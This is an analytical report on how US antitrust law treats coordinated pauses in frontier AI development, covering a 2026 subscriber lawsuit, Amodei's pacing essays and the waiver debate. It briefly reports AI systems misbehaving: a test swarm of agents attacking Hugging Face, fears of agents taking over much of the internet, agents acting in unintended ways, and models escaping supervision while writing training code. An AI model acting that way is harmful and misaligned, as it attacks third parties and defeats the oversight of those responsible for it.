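**Several developers must take part.** Felstead's main evidence is a 2023 open letter in which the Future of Life Institute asked all developers to stop large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no developer stopped. Felstead says this was because none could be confident the others would follow. But the failure of a public appeal does not show that a pause by one company achieves nothing. A company that stops training a dangerous model at least prevents the harm that model would have done, and others may follow its example. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the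 Frontier, Part 2*, maintains that other companies become more interested in a responsible practice once recruits tell them they chose Anthropic because of it.

This objection has limited force where a single careless release could cause a catastrophe. If A withholds a model that can help make a pathogen and B releases a similar one two months later, A's decision has protected the public for only two months. Amodei himself does not think self-regulation is enough. He warns that a single company that fails to comply could endanger the public, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

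**A credible pause requires commitment, notice, verification and penalties.** Some of these could come from outside the group. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary on techtrenches.dev, objects that outsiders cannot audit Anthropic's delay of a training run because nobody outside the company saw the original start date. But it accepts that something did move, because Anthropic had already disclosed a delay to investors in October, and a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. An independent evaluator working inside the company could provide further proof. Rivals who had promised A nothing could then believe that it had stopped.

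Such evidence shows rivals what A has already done, but it gives them little assurance about what A will do next month, because A can change its mind without having lied. The premise is therefore right about commitment and penalties, which are hard to supply without an agreement or a law, but it goes too far on verification, which does not need an agreement among rivals.

**The same features prove an agreement, though some are stronger evidence than others.** Notice of a dangerous capability is weaker evidence because it is also a warning, and members of the Frontier Model Forum already exchange warnings of that kind. An auditor's confirmation that A has followed its own published policy is also weaker, because it contains no information about B. A clause that makes B pay C a penalty for resuming early is stronger, because it is hard to explain except as part of an agreement between them.

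Developers can still be sued if they leave out the formal terms. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the September complaint relies on the companies' public statements. The companies had no contract, and the court must decide whether their statements amount to an agreement.

If developers have signed a contract, the dispute will be about whether the agreement is reasonable, not whether it exists. Detailed terms can then help the defence. A written trigger, an outside tester and a fixed end show that the pause goes no further than the danger requires. A vague understanding to "go slower" would be harder to prove but also harder to justify. This benefit of detailed terms is the best objection to Felstead's argument, but it disappears if the court applies the per se rule, because the judge would then not consider how carefully the developers had drafted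 the pause.

**Safety may not count as a justification.** The engineers' case supports this, so the developers would have to point to a benefit for customers, such as more reliable models. A plaintiff would ask why each company could not test and repair its own model without stopping the others. The developers would need a technical answer, for example that a training method they all use caused the failure and that no available test detects the problem early.

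Even if a court might eventually uphold a well-designed pause, Felstead thinks the prospect of years of litigation could lead a company's lawyers to advise against signing.

### Separate contracts with one auditor

A court can find an agreement among rivals A, B and C even though each signs only with the mutual auditor. In a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, one organisation (the hub) makes similar agreements with several competitors (the spokes). If the competitors also have an understanding with each other (the rim), a court can treat it as a direct agreement between rivals. Without a rim, there are only separate agreements between firms at different levels of the market, which courts normally judge under the rule of reason.

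In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a Texas cinema chain wrote to eight film distributors and asked each to impose minimum ticket prices on cheaper cinemas that showed films after their first run. Every letter named all eight recipients. A distributor that imposed the terms alone risked losing business to the others, but all could gain if they all did so. The distributors largely complied, and the Supreme Court found an agreement among them, although there was no direct evidence that they had spoken to each other. The Court held that it was enough that each knew of the common plan and took part.

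*Toys "R" Us v. FTC* (2000) involved a similar hub-and-spoke arrangement. The retailer persuaded toy makers to limit what they sold to warehouse clubs, which undercut its prices. Several makers would do this only if their competitors did the same, and the retailer passed assurances between them. The federal appeals court in Chicago upheld the FTC's finding that the toy makers had agreed with each other.

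The auditor's contracts would be easier to attack than the letters in Texas because their terms show the rim, meaning the agreement among competitors. B promises to stop training when A's model fails, which makes little commercial sense unless A has promised to stop when B's model fails. Felstead considers the auditor version more defensible than a direct contract, but he also thinks these cross-commitments may work like a coordinated restriction, since one firm's failed test suppresses another firm's output.

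The case changes if the developers make no commitments to each other, and each promises the auditor only that it will pause its own model if that model fails. B signs because its customers or insurers want an independent check, and it would sign whether or not A did. *In re Musical Instruments and Equipment Antitrust Litigation* (2015) would help B. Guitar makers had each adopted rules on minimum advertised prices after pressure from Guitar Center, the largest retailer in the market. The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of the claim that they had conspired, because each had its own reason to satisfy an important customer.

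This change gives up the third step of the scheme, but a substitute could preserve much of it. The auditor could publish A's failure, and B's contract could require B to run the same test on its own model within two weeks. B would pause only if its model failed. If the models are similar, B's will probably fail too. This would protect the public less well than the original step if the capability emerges late in training, because B could pass in March and have a dangerous model by May. Repeating the test during training would reduce that risk.

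A court would be more suspicious if A, B and C jointly chose the auditor, paid for it and set the pass mark, because they could then use the auditor to control each other's releases. Felstead suggests exploring whether the auditor could qualify as a standards organisation under the research Act. That would give the auditor rule-of-reason treatment for its work on standards, but it would not protect the developers' promises to pause. The auditor can also be liable alongside the developers, as the hub of a hub-and-spoke conspiracy. A small non-profit evaluator could not pay a treble-damages award, so it might refuse to relay pause orders between competitors.

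### One failed test, several legal answers

Developer A tests a new model and finds that it could guide an amateur through making a dangerous pathogen. A stops training and publishes a warning. Developers B and C are training models of similar size. Each reads the warning, worries about its own model and stops the next day. They have had no contact, so there is no agreement and Section 1 does not apply, even if each expected the other to stop.

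If B's head of research instead phones their counterpart at C beforehand and says that B will stop if C does, and the counterpart replies "understood", a jury could find that the companies had an agreement even though nobody signed anything. The two companies have no joint project that might justify the agreement, so a plaintiff would ask the court to apply the per se rule. A's warning would still be lawful because A asked for nothing in return.

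B could make the offer on its website rather than by phone, and C could stop a day later without ever replying. A plaintiff would then have to show that C was accepting B's offer rather than reacting to A's warning, though making the offer in public does not make it lawful. C's internal emails might settle the question. C has a good defence if its staff discussed only the pathogen test, but not if they wrote "B is in, so we can afford this".

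If the three companies had signed a contract a year earlier under which one failure stops all of them, they would clearly have an agreement, and its lawfulness would depend first on whether the pause serves any joint work. The contract might also set up a joint investigation, in which B and C hand over copies of their half-trained models for the same test. They freeze training for the three weeks the test takes, because results from a model that keeps changing would soon be out of date. There is a fair argument that this freeze is an ancillary restraint.

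The claim weakens once the pause lasts longer than the safety work. B's model passes after three weeks, but the contract keeps B paused until A has repaired its own model five weeks later. The developers could argue that a common restart removes A's temptation to rush the repair. A plaintiff would answer that it mainly protects A from falling behind, and would compare it with the carmakers' common date for installing smog equipment. Letting each developer resume when its own model passes would carry less legal risk, but would give A a stronger reason to hide a failure.

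If an official phones all three companies and urges them to pause, and they agree among themselves to do so, the official's informal involvement gives them little protection under antitrust law. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies that had bought surplus petrol to support its price argued that federal officials had known and approved. The Supreme Court held that tacit approval by officials could not give them immunity.

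The answer is different if Congress orders every developer to stop training when a federal agency finds the dangerous capability, because B and C then stop because the law requires it. In *Fisher v. City of Berkeley* (1986), the Supreme Court rejected landlords' claim that a city's rent controls were a form of price fixing, reasoning that a limit a government imposes unilaterally does not become an agreement when people obey it. A statute can also let the agency give notice, inspectors verify compliance and courts impose penalties, which would supply the features that Felstead thinks a credible pause needs without requiring a promise between competitors.

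There are several proposals for such a law. Diario TI reports that Amodei's proposal would block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety. An expert agency would set the thresholds, and he has not suggested any figures. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have gone further with a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. In June, Felstead judged that a statutory duty to pause would be the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term.

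A law could instead permit developers to agree on a pause without requiring one. Felstead has proposed a narrow amendment to the research Act that would allow output restrictions linked to specific safety triggers, through a transparent, time-limited and reviewable process. The developers would still have an agreement, and a plaintiff could argue that the agreement did not meet the amendment's conditions.

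State legislatures have less freedom than Congress, because federal antitrust law overrides conflicting state law. California once required wine producers to file resale prices and wholesalers to charge those prices. In *California Retail Liquor Dealers Association v. Midcal Aluminum* (1980), the Supreme Court struck down this system because private companies chose the prices and the state enforced them without reviewing whether they were reasonable. A state law that made every developer pause whenever an auditor chosen by the industry said so could fail for the same reason. The law would be more likely to survive if state officials set the threshold and reviewed each decision.

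Even a valid federal mandate protects only the conduct it requires. If the statute requires a 60-day pause and A, B and C agree to wait 90 days, Section 1 still applies to their agreement to wait the extra 30.

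## The 2026 call to slow down and the subscribers' lawsuit

In September 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged agreement. The agreement has no known written terms, whereas Alaga and Schuett's pause schemes mostly rely on written promises. The subscribers' evidence is an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, his rivals' public replies and an earlier letter from employees.

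### The employees' letter of July

On 28 July 2026 staff at the leading developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Fortune (2026) reported more than 1,200 signatures, including those of Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories warned that AI systems might soon automate AI research and speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to control the results. They wrote that each company was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing (deliberately slowing gains in capability so that safety work can keep up), but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

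The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduced the letter's text and an early count of 546 signatures from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google. Senior researchers at Meta also signed, but SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was absent. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that OpenAI had helped shape its language and had discussed slowing down with White House officials, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). One OpenAI signatory, Geoff Penington, said that coordinating a slowdown would raise antitrust issues.

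### Amodei's essay and the replies

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and called for a slower pace now. He argued that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because developers were using it to build the next generation. He also cited a July test in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

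He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. Now, he argued, an extra year or two spent studying current models could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for others.
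2. **Democratic coordination.** Developers in democratic countries agree on "common safety standards as well as limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress".
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The antitrust problem lies in the second step. Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging, and will require government support", and he asked for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. According to Holland & Knight, he suggested that developers might jointly limit the computing power they use for training, the structure of their training runs, and the use of AI to improve AI. Developers compete on all three, so a joint limit on any of them would be much easier to challenge than a shared method for testing models.

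Altman replied the same day that he agreed on the need to pace frontier AI development, and that OpenAI had been discussing it internally for weeks. He also promised to admit independent evaluators. On 13 September he added that OpenAI welcomed federal safety requirements but saw no need to wait for "an anti-trust exemption or legislation" before starting work. Musk responded "Dario is right", as quoted in The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*.

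Accounts differ on whether Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, backed the proposal. News reports list him among those who agreed on 12 September, but Holland & Knight name only Altman and Musk. The antitrust lawyer Miller includes all three but says they endorsed "variations" of the proposal, which is more accurate than saying they accepted it.

| Executive | What he reportedly endorsed | What he reportedly promised |
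|---|---|---|
| Amodei, Anthropic | All three steps | Embedded evaluators |
| Altman, OpenAI | Pacing in general, independent evaluators, shared safety standards, a federal framework | Independent evaluators with employee-like access |
| Musk, SpaceXAI | Amodei's position, without naming any step | Nothing specific |
| Hassabis, Google DeepMind | The need for a slower pace | Nothing specific |

### The complaint

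The subscribers sued in the federal court for the Northern District of California on 18 September, six days after the essay. *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026) gives the case name as Buist v. Anthropic. According to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*, the four named plaintiffs live in Florida and California and pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini. They want to represent all paying subscribers to those services in the United States.

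The subscribers allege that the four companies agreed to slow the development of their models. They say the coordination began to take shape with the July letter and mostly took place on 12 September. They argue that a slow-down would reduce the value of what they pay for. They also say that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", in a passage quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. This argument closely follows the Supreme Court's reasoning in the engineers' case of 1978.

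The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down for its own reasons. They oppose a decision to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", in words quoted by Huamani. News coverage has focused on the alleged harm, not the remedy. Federal law would allow the plaintiffs to seek treble damages and an injunction against any joint slow-down.

The companies did not immediately comment on the suit. On 3 October Levine noted that the court had not certified a class, so the four plaintiffs could not yet represent everyone else. The court does not appear to have ruled on the companies' liability by December.

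### Do public statements amount to an agreement?

The plaintiffs' first obstacle is *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), another suit by subscribers, who accused regional telephone companies of agreeing to stay out of each other's territories. Their complaint showed that the companies had behaved alike and quoted a chief executive who had said publicly that competing in a neighbour's territory might make quick money but would not be right. The Supreme Court ruled that the suit should not go ahead because the subscribers had to allege facts that plausibly suggested an agreement, and each company had obvious reasons of its own to stay in its own territory.

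The Court was protecting conscious parallelism, in which the few sellers in a market watch and follow each other without an agreement.

The AI subscribers have some evidence that the telephone subscribers lacked. Amodei addressed his competitors as an industry and proposed detailed joint limits, and three of them responded favourably within hours. The AI subscribers can compare this to *Interstate Circuit*, where the Supreme Court inferred an agreement from the film distributors' response to a common plan.

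Courts also look for "plus factors", circumstances that make an agreement more likely than independent choice. One is conduct that would hurt a company unless its rivals did the same. The July letter helps the plaintiffs here, because the signatories wrote that competition discouraged any one company from slowing alone. Amodei's statement in the essay that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage" also helps them. He may have meant only that careful companies should not suffer for their care, but a plaintiff's lawyer would read the sentence as describing the benefit of a cartel.

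The plaintiffs' difficulty is saying what the four companies agreed to do. In *Monsanto v. Spray-Rite* (1984) the Supreme Court required evidence of a "conscious commitment to a common scheme", and a company does not make such a commitment by saying that a rival is right. None of the reported replies contains a rate of progress, a limit on computing power or a date. Altman's one specific promise was to admit evaluators, which OpenAI can do alone and without restricting output. Amodei had presented joint limits as a future step that needed the government's help, so even a rival who accepted his whole plan would have accepted that condition.

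Altman's 13 September post helps the plaintiffs more than any of the other replies. They can read it as an announcement that OpenAI would begin coordinating without legal permission, especially since he also wrote that he looked forward to working with colleagues across the industry on shared standards. But the work he proposed to start was giving people confidence in AI's safety, and he hoped other companies would learn from OpenAI's approaches and propose their own. A judge could fairly read this as an invitation to compare safety methods, which companies can do without agreeing on how fast to build.

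The evidence is also uneven across the defendants. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the July letter and made matching promises about evaluators. SpaceXAI did not endorse the letter, and the case against it may depend on Musk's three words. A day after the essay, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, backed independent auditors and "broader efforts" to put the idea into practice, but the plaintiffs did not sue Microsoft. They may have had good reasons, since Microsoft is better known for selling other developers' models than for its own. Still, leaving Microsoft out makes it harder to argue that a public endorsement is enough to join the conspiracy. A court has to ask whether each company joined, and it could dismiss the claim against one while letting the rest continue.

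Antitrust suits that cite public statements have gone further when the companies also acted on those statements. Travellers sued the four largest American airlines in 2015 for limiting the number of seats they offered, and pointed to executives who had publicly praised "capacity discipline". A federal judge in Washington let the suit go ahead in 2016, and Southwest and American later settled for a combined $60 million without admitting wrongdoing. The travellers could describe years of restrained growth in seats, whereas the AI subscribers sued after six days, before anyone could have seen whether the four companies' progress had slowed.

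Later events have slightly strengthened the subscribers' case. Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks in training its next model, disclosed in November, is the kind of slow-down they predicted. It would help them more if the other three companies had delayed similar runs at about the same time without good reasons of their own. Whether a company had such reasons might be hard to judge. OpenAI, for example, had paused training for a little more than two weeks in the summer, before Amodei's essay, because its own agents were behaving in ways it had not intended. That problem would explain a pause even without an agreement between rivals.

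If the complaint survives a motion to dismiss, the plaintiffs can demand internal emails and question executives under oath. The timing of the replies would then matter. If Amodei sent his rivals the essay in advance and they worked out their responses with him, a jury could infer an agreement. If they read it when everyone else did, their quick replies would show only that they were already thinking about the subject. The plaintiffs would also examine how the July letter was drafted, because Altman's account of OpenAI's part in it suggests that at least some of the companies discussed the wording.

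The Federal Trade Commission can charge a company with inviting a rival to collude without showing that the rival accepted. In 2006, Valassis, a publisher of newspaper advertising inserts, settled charges that its chief executive had used a call with stock analysts to offer to end a price war with its main rival. Subscribers cannot bring this kind of claim.

### Asking the government for limits

The companies have a separate defence for the parts of the record addressed to the government. Under the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, competitors may jointly lobby for laws that would restrict competition. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), railways had run a publicity campaign, some of it deceptive, for laws that would hurt the trucking industry. The Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act does not cover attempts to influence legislation, even when the motive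 is to injure a competitor. In *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965), it applied the same rule to lobbying executive officials.

The July letter fits this protection well because the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort and made no requests of each other. The doctrine also covers Amodei's call for governments to make evaluators compulsory and his request for a waiver. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking for regulation or even for an antitrust exemption.

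The protection does not cover restraints that companies impose themselves. In *Superior Court Trial Lawyers*, lawyers who had boycotted for higher fees also argued that they were petitioning the government. The Supreme Court distinguished them from the railways, which had sought a restraint through legislation, because the lawyers had first imposed a restraint themselves in order to obtain legislation. A joint limit on training runs, meant to last until Congress acted, would lose the protection for the same reason.

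A private standards body does not count as the government either. Makers of steel electrical conduit packed a fire-safety association's annual meeting with new members to vote down a rival plastic product. Many states and cities routinely adopted the association's code as law, so the steel makers argued that they were in effect lobbying legislators. The Court rejected that argument in *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988). Developers who agreed on a maximum rate of progress at an industry forum would be in a similar position, even if they expected regulators to copy the limit.

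So the second step of Amodei's plan is only partly protected. The doctrine covers the request for government support. The suggestion that companies agree on limits is addressed to companies, and the doctrine does not cover any agreement that results. The right to free speech lets Amodei publish the suggestion, but a court can still use his words as evidence of what the companies later agreed. In *Pennington* the Court let trial judges decide whether to admit even protected lobbying to show the purpose and character of other conduct. The plaintiffs could therefore try to use the July letter to explain the events of September, though they could not win damages for the letter itself.

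### What the subscribers would have to have lost

Private plaintiffs who want damages must show an injury to their "business or property" as well as an unlawful agreement. The Supreme Court held in *Reiter v. Sonotone* (1979) that consumers who overpay because of a cartel have such an injury. The loss must also be an antitrust injury, meaning it results from the reduction in competition that makes the conduct illegal. The AI subscribers' theory meets that test in principle. If rivals agree to improve their products more slowly and keep charging the same fee, customers get less for their money, much as they would after a price rise.

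The subscribers' loss is hard to prove. On the day of the suit, they had the same models at the same prices as before the essay. Their loss lies in the models they would have received after that date without the alleged agreement. To measure it, an expert would have to estimate when each company would otherwise have released its next model, how much better that model would have been and what subscribers would have paid for it.

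Suppose a model that would have launched in January launches in March instead, and a subscriber paying 20 dollars a month would have valued the improved service at 2 dollars a month more. The subscriber would lose 4 dollars. The subscriber would lose nothing if the company would have kept the better model for a more expensive plan, or if its own safety tests would have delayed the launch until March anyway. A programmer might have valued the new model at 50 dollars a month more, and someone who uses a chatbot for recipes might not have noticed the difference. This variation makes it harder to treat all subscribers as one class.

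Plaintiffs do not have to resolve all of this uncertainty. In *Bigelow v. RKO Radio Pictures* (1946), the Supreme Court allowed a jury to make a reasonable estimate of damages once the plaintiff had proved that the violation caused some loss, because otherwise wrongdoers would profit from the uncertainty they had created. But the subscribers would first have to prove that they suffered some loss. An injunction suits future harm better, since the Clayton Act allows one against "threatened loss or damage". The subscribers would still need to show that the threat is real, which again depends on whether an agreement exists.

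In 2026 Rita Lin, another judge in the same federal district, dismissed consumer claims that Google's search deals had stifled innovation. As in the suit against the AI developers, the alleged harm included improvements that never reached consumers. The AI subscribers are in a weaker position in one respect, because Google's deals were actual contracts with other companies. A court in Washington had also held in 2024 that Google had used such deals to maintain a search monopoly unlawfully.

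The AI subscribers are better placed in other respects. They pay a monthly fee, which a court could use to calculate their loss, whereas people use Google's search engine without paying. Frontier developers have also released new models every few months, so an expert could compare the pace of releases before and after September 2026. Google's deals were mostly with companies that distribute its search engine, while the alleged agreement between the AI companies is among direct competitors, which courts treat more severely. Judge Lin's decision does not bind other judges, even in her own district, but the companies' lawyers have good reason to cite it.

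### The size of the threat

Weak claims can still deter companies because of the way antitrust damages add up. The following figures are an illustration and not an estimate from the case:

| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Subscribers in the class | 10 million |
| Loss per subscriber | 20 dollars |
| Proven loss | 200 million dollars |
| After trebling | 600 million dollars |
| Most that the plaintiffs could collect from any one defendant | 600 million dollars |

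Because each defendant is liable for the whole sum, a company that only posted a few words of support could in theory owe as much as the company that proposed the plan, if a jury found that it had joined.

No subscriber would hire a lawyer to recover 20 or even 60 dollars, so the claim is only worth bringing for millions of people at once. The decision on class certification therefore matters nearly as much to the companies as a verdict. The class could shrink if a company's subscription contracts send disputes to private arbitration and rule out class actions.

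A company's lawyers would discount the total heavily. At a 5 per cent chance of losing, the expected cost is 30 million dollars, plus the cost of legal defence. Large developers can afford that, but it adds to the collective action problem that already discourages caution. A lawyer may well advise the company to continue its own safety work and skip the meeting with its rivals.

Amodei's own writing shows a possible sign of such caution. In September he described the second step as coordination between companies, with government support. In his November essay he described it as democratic governments and industry working together to govern the pace of AI. He then outlined possible legislation and listed steps that Anthropic had taken voluntarily and unilaterally. The change is consistent with advice from an antitrust lawyer, but also with Amodei having simply moved on to the details of a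 law, which he had preferred from the start.

### Do private agreements displace binding law?

The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, told reporters that AI could "kill us all" if "private self-serving agreements" between the most powerful companies control safety. On this view, the agreement is itself a safety problem, because companies that write their own rules can choose the limits that cost them least, relax them when the market changes and tell Congress it doesn't need to act. Voters have no say in the terms, and no court can enforce them on the public's behalf.

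Others outside the case have similar worries. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure makes the risks worse, but doubts that the industry should police itself. He also points out that Anthropic was leading the race when its chief executive proposed to slow it. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. Yet they also propose a structure for safety talks until there is better leadership in Washington, and so concede that some talks may have to take place before there is a law.

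The smog case gives the argument some historical support, because the carmakers gave regulators a joint estimate of what was technically possible. If AI developers agreed on a comfortable pace and then jointly told Congress that nothing slower was feasible, legislators would have no dissenting company to consult.

The September proposal was largely a request for binding law, which is the best answer to the complaint that private agreements keep a law from being passed. *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, quotes Amodei calling regulation of all American frontier developers the "most effective method of pacing", because it would also cover companies unwilling to cooperate. The magazine objects to that as well, because heavy regulation would protect large companies from new ones. This is a reasonable concern about how Congress might draft a law, but it is inconsistent with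 the complaint about private agreements.

A private agreement also can't displace a law unless one is on the way, and President Trump publicly rejected the calls for regulation in September. A court order against joint pacing would therefore have left each company to slow down alone or keep racing, with no public rules replacing the private ones. The plaintiffs reply that a competitive market makes companies accountable. That may be true of faults that subscribers notice, such as false answers, but it is much less convincing for an attack by runaway agents on strangers, the danger that prompted the essay.

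This answer is stronger for the autumn of 2026 than for the longer run. Developers could later cite an agreement that fills a regulatory gap today as a reason not to regulate, and companies that have paid for voluntary evaluators might resist an inspector with power to stop a training run. The agreement's terms could reduce some of this risk. Developers could agree that any joint commitment lapses when a statute takes effect, and that each member stays free to tell Congress that the limits are too lax. The carmakers' decree of 1982 similarly protected individual statements to regulators.

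## The request for an antitrust waiver

In the September essay behind the subscribers' lawsuit, Amodei also wrote that the government would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as quoted by The Indian Express. "Waiver" has no fixed meaning in antitrust law. It could mean a statute that makes some conduct legal, a promise by the federal agencies not to sue, or guidance on what they think the law already allows. Of these, only a statute would bind a court hearing a private suit.

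Anthropic had previously asked only for guidance. In June 2023 it told a federal agency that regulators should explain which kinds of safety coordination current antitrust law permits. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market research group, noted this in its comments to the Justice Department and the FTC. A company that asks for a waiver instead of guidance may want to do something it thinks the law forbids.

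### Safety talks and limits on pace

A waiver for "conversations" would not clearly cover agreements the companies reach in them. Suppose Anthropic, OpenAI and Google meet to compare incidents in which models escaped supervision while writing training code. Most of that exchange is probably lawful already. If they also agree that nobody will use such models for training before June, they have gone beyond conversation by limiting the pace of development.

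Several commentators thought Amodei was asking for more than talks. Miller describes a waiver that would let rivals discuss joint limits on pace, and *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express describes one that would let them agree on such limits. In October, Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a "broad exemption" for a coordinated slowdown. Such an exemption is much wider than the narrow waiver in the essay, though it is consistent with the essay's second step, which calls for limits on the rate of progress.

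OpenAI said it needed no waiver. Its policy chief, Chris Lehane, told reporters on 15 September that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks, according to NDTV Profit. He cited airlines as a precedent for competitors cooperating on safety. Airlines also illustrate the legal risk of cooperating on more than safety, because the four largest American carriers were sued for limiting the number of seats they offered, not for sharing safety information.

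The two companies did not necessarily disagree about the law. Lehane was talking about cooperation on safety and did not claim that OpenAI could agree with its rivals on a rate of progress. Amodei's plan included limits on that rate, and he had written that some forms of coordination were legally difficult.

### What changed in November

In his second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei relied much more on the government. He still considered a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and proposed five principles for a federal law. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, summarises them in detail:

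1. Developers assess the risks of a new frontier model before they train it or use it internally, as well as before release.
2. Government agencies, or outside bodies they license, test models and audit developers.
3. Evaluators with employee-like access work inside every frontier developer.
4. A developer waits, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to improve later ones.
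5. An agency sets capability thresholds and safety requirements, and blocks the training or use of a model that passes a threshold without meeting the requirements.

The five principles do not include an antitrust waiver. This does not mean that Amodei has withdrawn the request, but a waiver is less necessary under this plan. In September he had suggested that developers might jointly limit their computing power, but in November he preferred having an agency block unsafe models over capping computing power. An agency can block a model without any agreement among developers.

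Anthropic is also testing a shorter version of the fourth principle unilaterally. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research meant to make the next one more capable, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). It may still use the model for safety and security research. Anthropic needs no antitrust permission for this, and OpenAI could adopt the same rule without speaking to Anthropic.

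Amodei also does not want general protection from lawsuits. In a passage quoted in thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he argues that a company that complies with AI legislation should still be liable for harm it causes by failing to take reasonable care.

### How officials and rivals answered

FTC chair Andrew Ferguson gave the most hostile official response. At Georgetown University on 15 September, he said that companies asking for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time set off "all of my alarm bells". He argued that regulation would raise barriers for new companies and protect established ones from challenge, and he compared requesting both to digging a moat. Ferguson said this was his personal opinion and that President Trump would set AI policy.

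Stanley Woodward of the Justice Department was more welcoming, but he too thought the existing rules could accommodate cooperation on safety. Any frontier developer with a specific concern "would get a meeting", he said, in remarks quoted by Mondaq. The companies would have to describe what they want to do. That would be easy for a shared test for biological weapons risks, but if they proposed slowing the whole industry, the Department would probably ask what each company planned to withhold from its customers.

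Two enforcers from the previous administration also rejected an exemption. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC, argued that existing laws deal with "dangerous, unvetted or defective products". In her view, the government can act against an unsafe model without the developers' cooperation. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Antitrust Division, said that AI companies do not need to coordinate to deliver safe products, and that antitrust law does not prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety and security.

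Kanter is right about joint tests and warnings, but his argument doesn't cover the race that worries Amodei. A company that can make its own model safe may still lose customers to a less careful rival if it slows down. Khan's argument depends on the government acting before harm occurs, but many product laws work mainly by punishing companies afterwards.

Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, wrote that the rules for such an important technology cannot come from "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver". Cohere competes with those companies, so it has an interest in the outcome, but it is also the kind of firm that joint limits could harm. PYMNTS reported that some lawmakers also worried that a waiver would strengthen the largest developers.

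*AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported three days after the essay that Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, had pressed congressional leaders to hold a vote on their own AI bill.

The antitrust experts who answered the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in November mostly opposed an exemption but wanted guidance. One pointed to a long history of industries using safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Another cited the engineers' case to warn agencies and courts not to weigh lost competition against benefits of a different kind. The second expert preferred guidance because agencies can easily amend or withdraw it when technology changes. Companies that rely on guidance therefore risk having it withdrawn during a joint project.

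### Would a waiver protect incumbents?

Ferguson's objection is stronger for regulation and a waiver together than for either alone. Compliance with a safety law may cost a small developer almost as much as a large one, which discourages new entrants. A waiver could then let the large developers stop competing on how quickly they improve their models. Customers would lose both the new entrants and much of the competition among the large developers.

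In the dispute over Amodei's second essay, David Sacks, a co-chair of the president's science and technology advisory council, accused Anthropic of lobbying for a law that would cover models trained with as few as 10²⁵ calculations, as OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?* reports. Current frontier models take about 10²⁷, or 100 times as many. California and New York set their thresholds at 10²⁶. Sacks argued that a start-up that adapts an existing model trained with 10²⁵ calculations might have to meet all the duties of a frontier developer.

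Amodei wrote that the regulation he supports applies "entirely or disproportionately" to frontier companies. Anthropic could want a low threshold for reasons other than harming competitors, since training methods improve and a smaller model may later be dangerous. But if Sacks's account of the draft is accurate, the law would apply well below the current frontier, and Congress would have to add exceptions for smaller companies.

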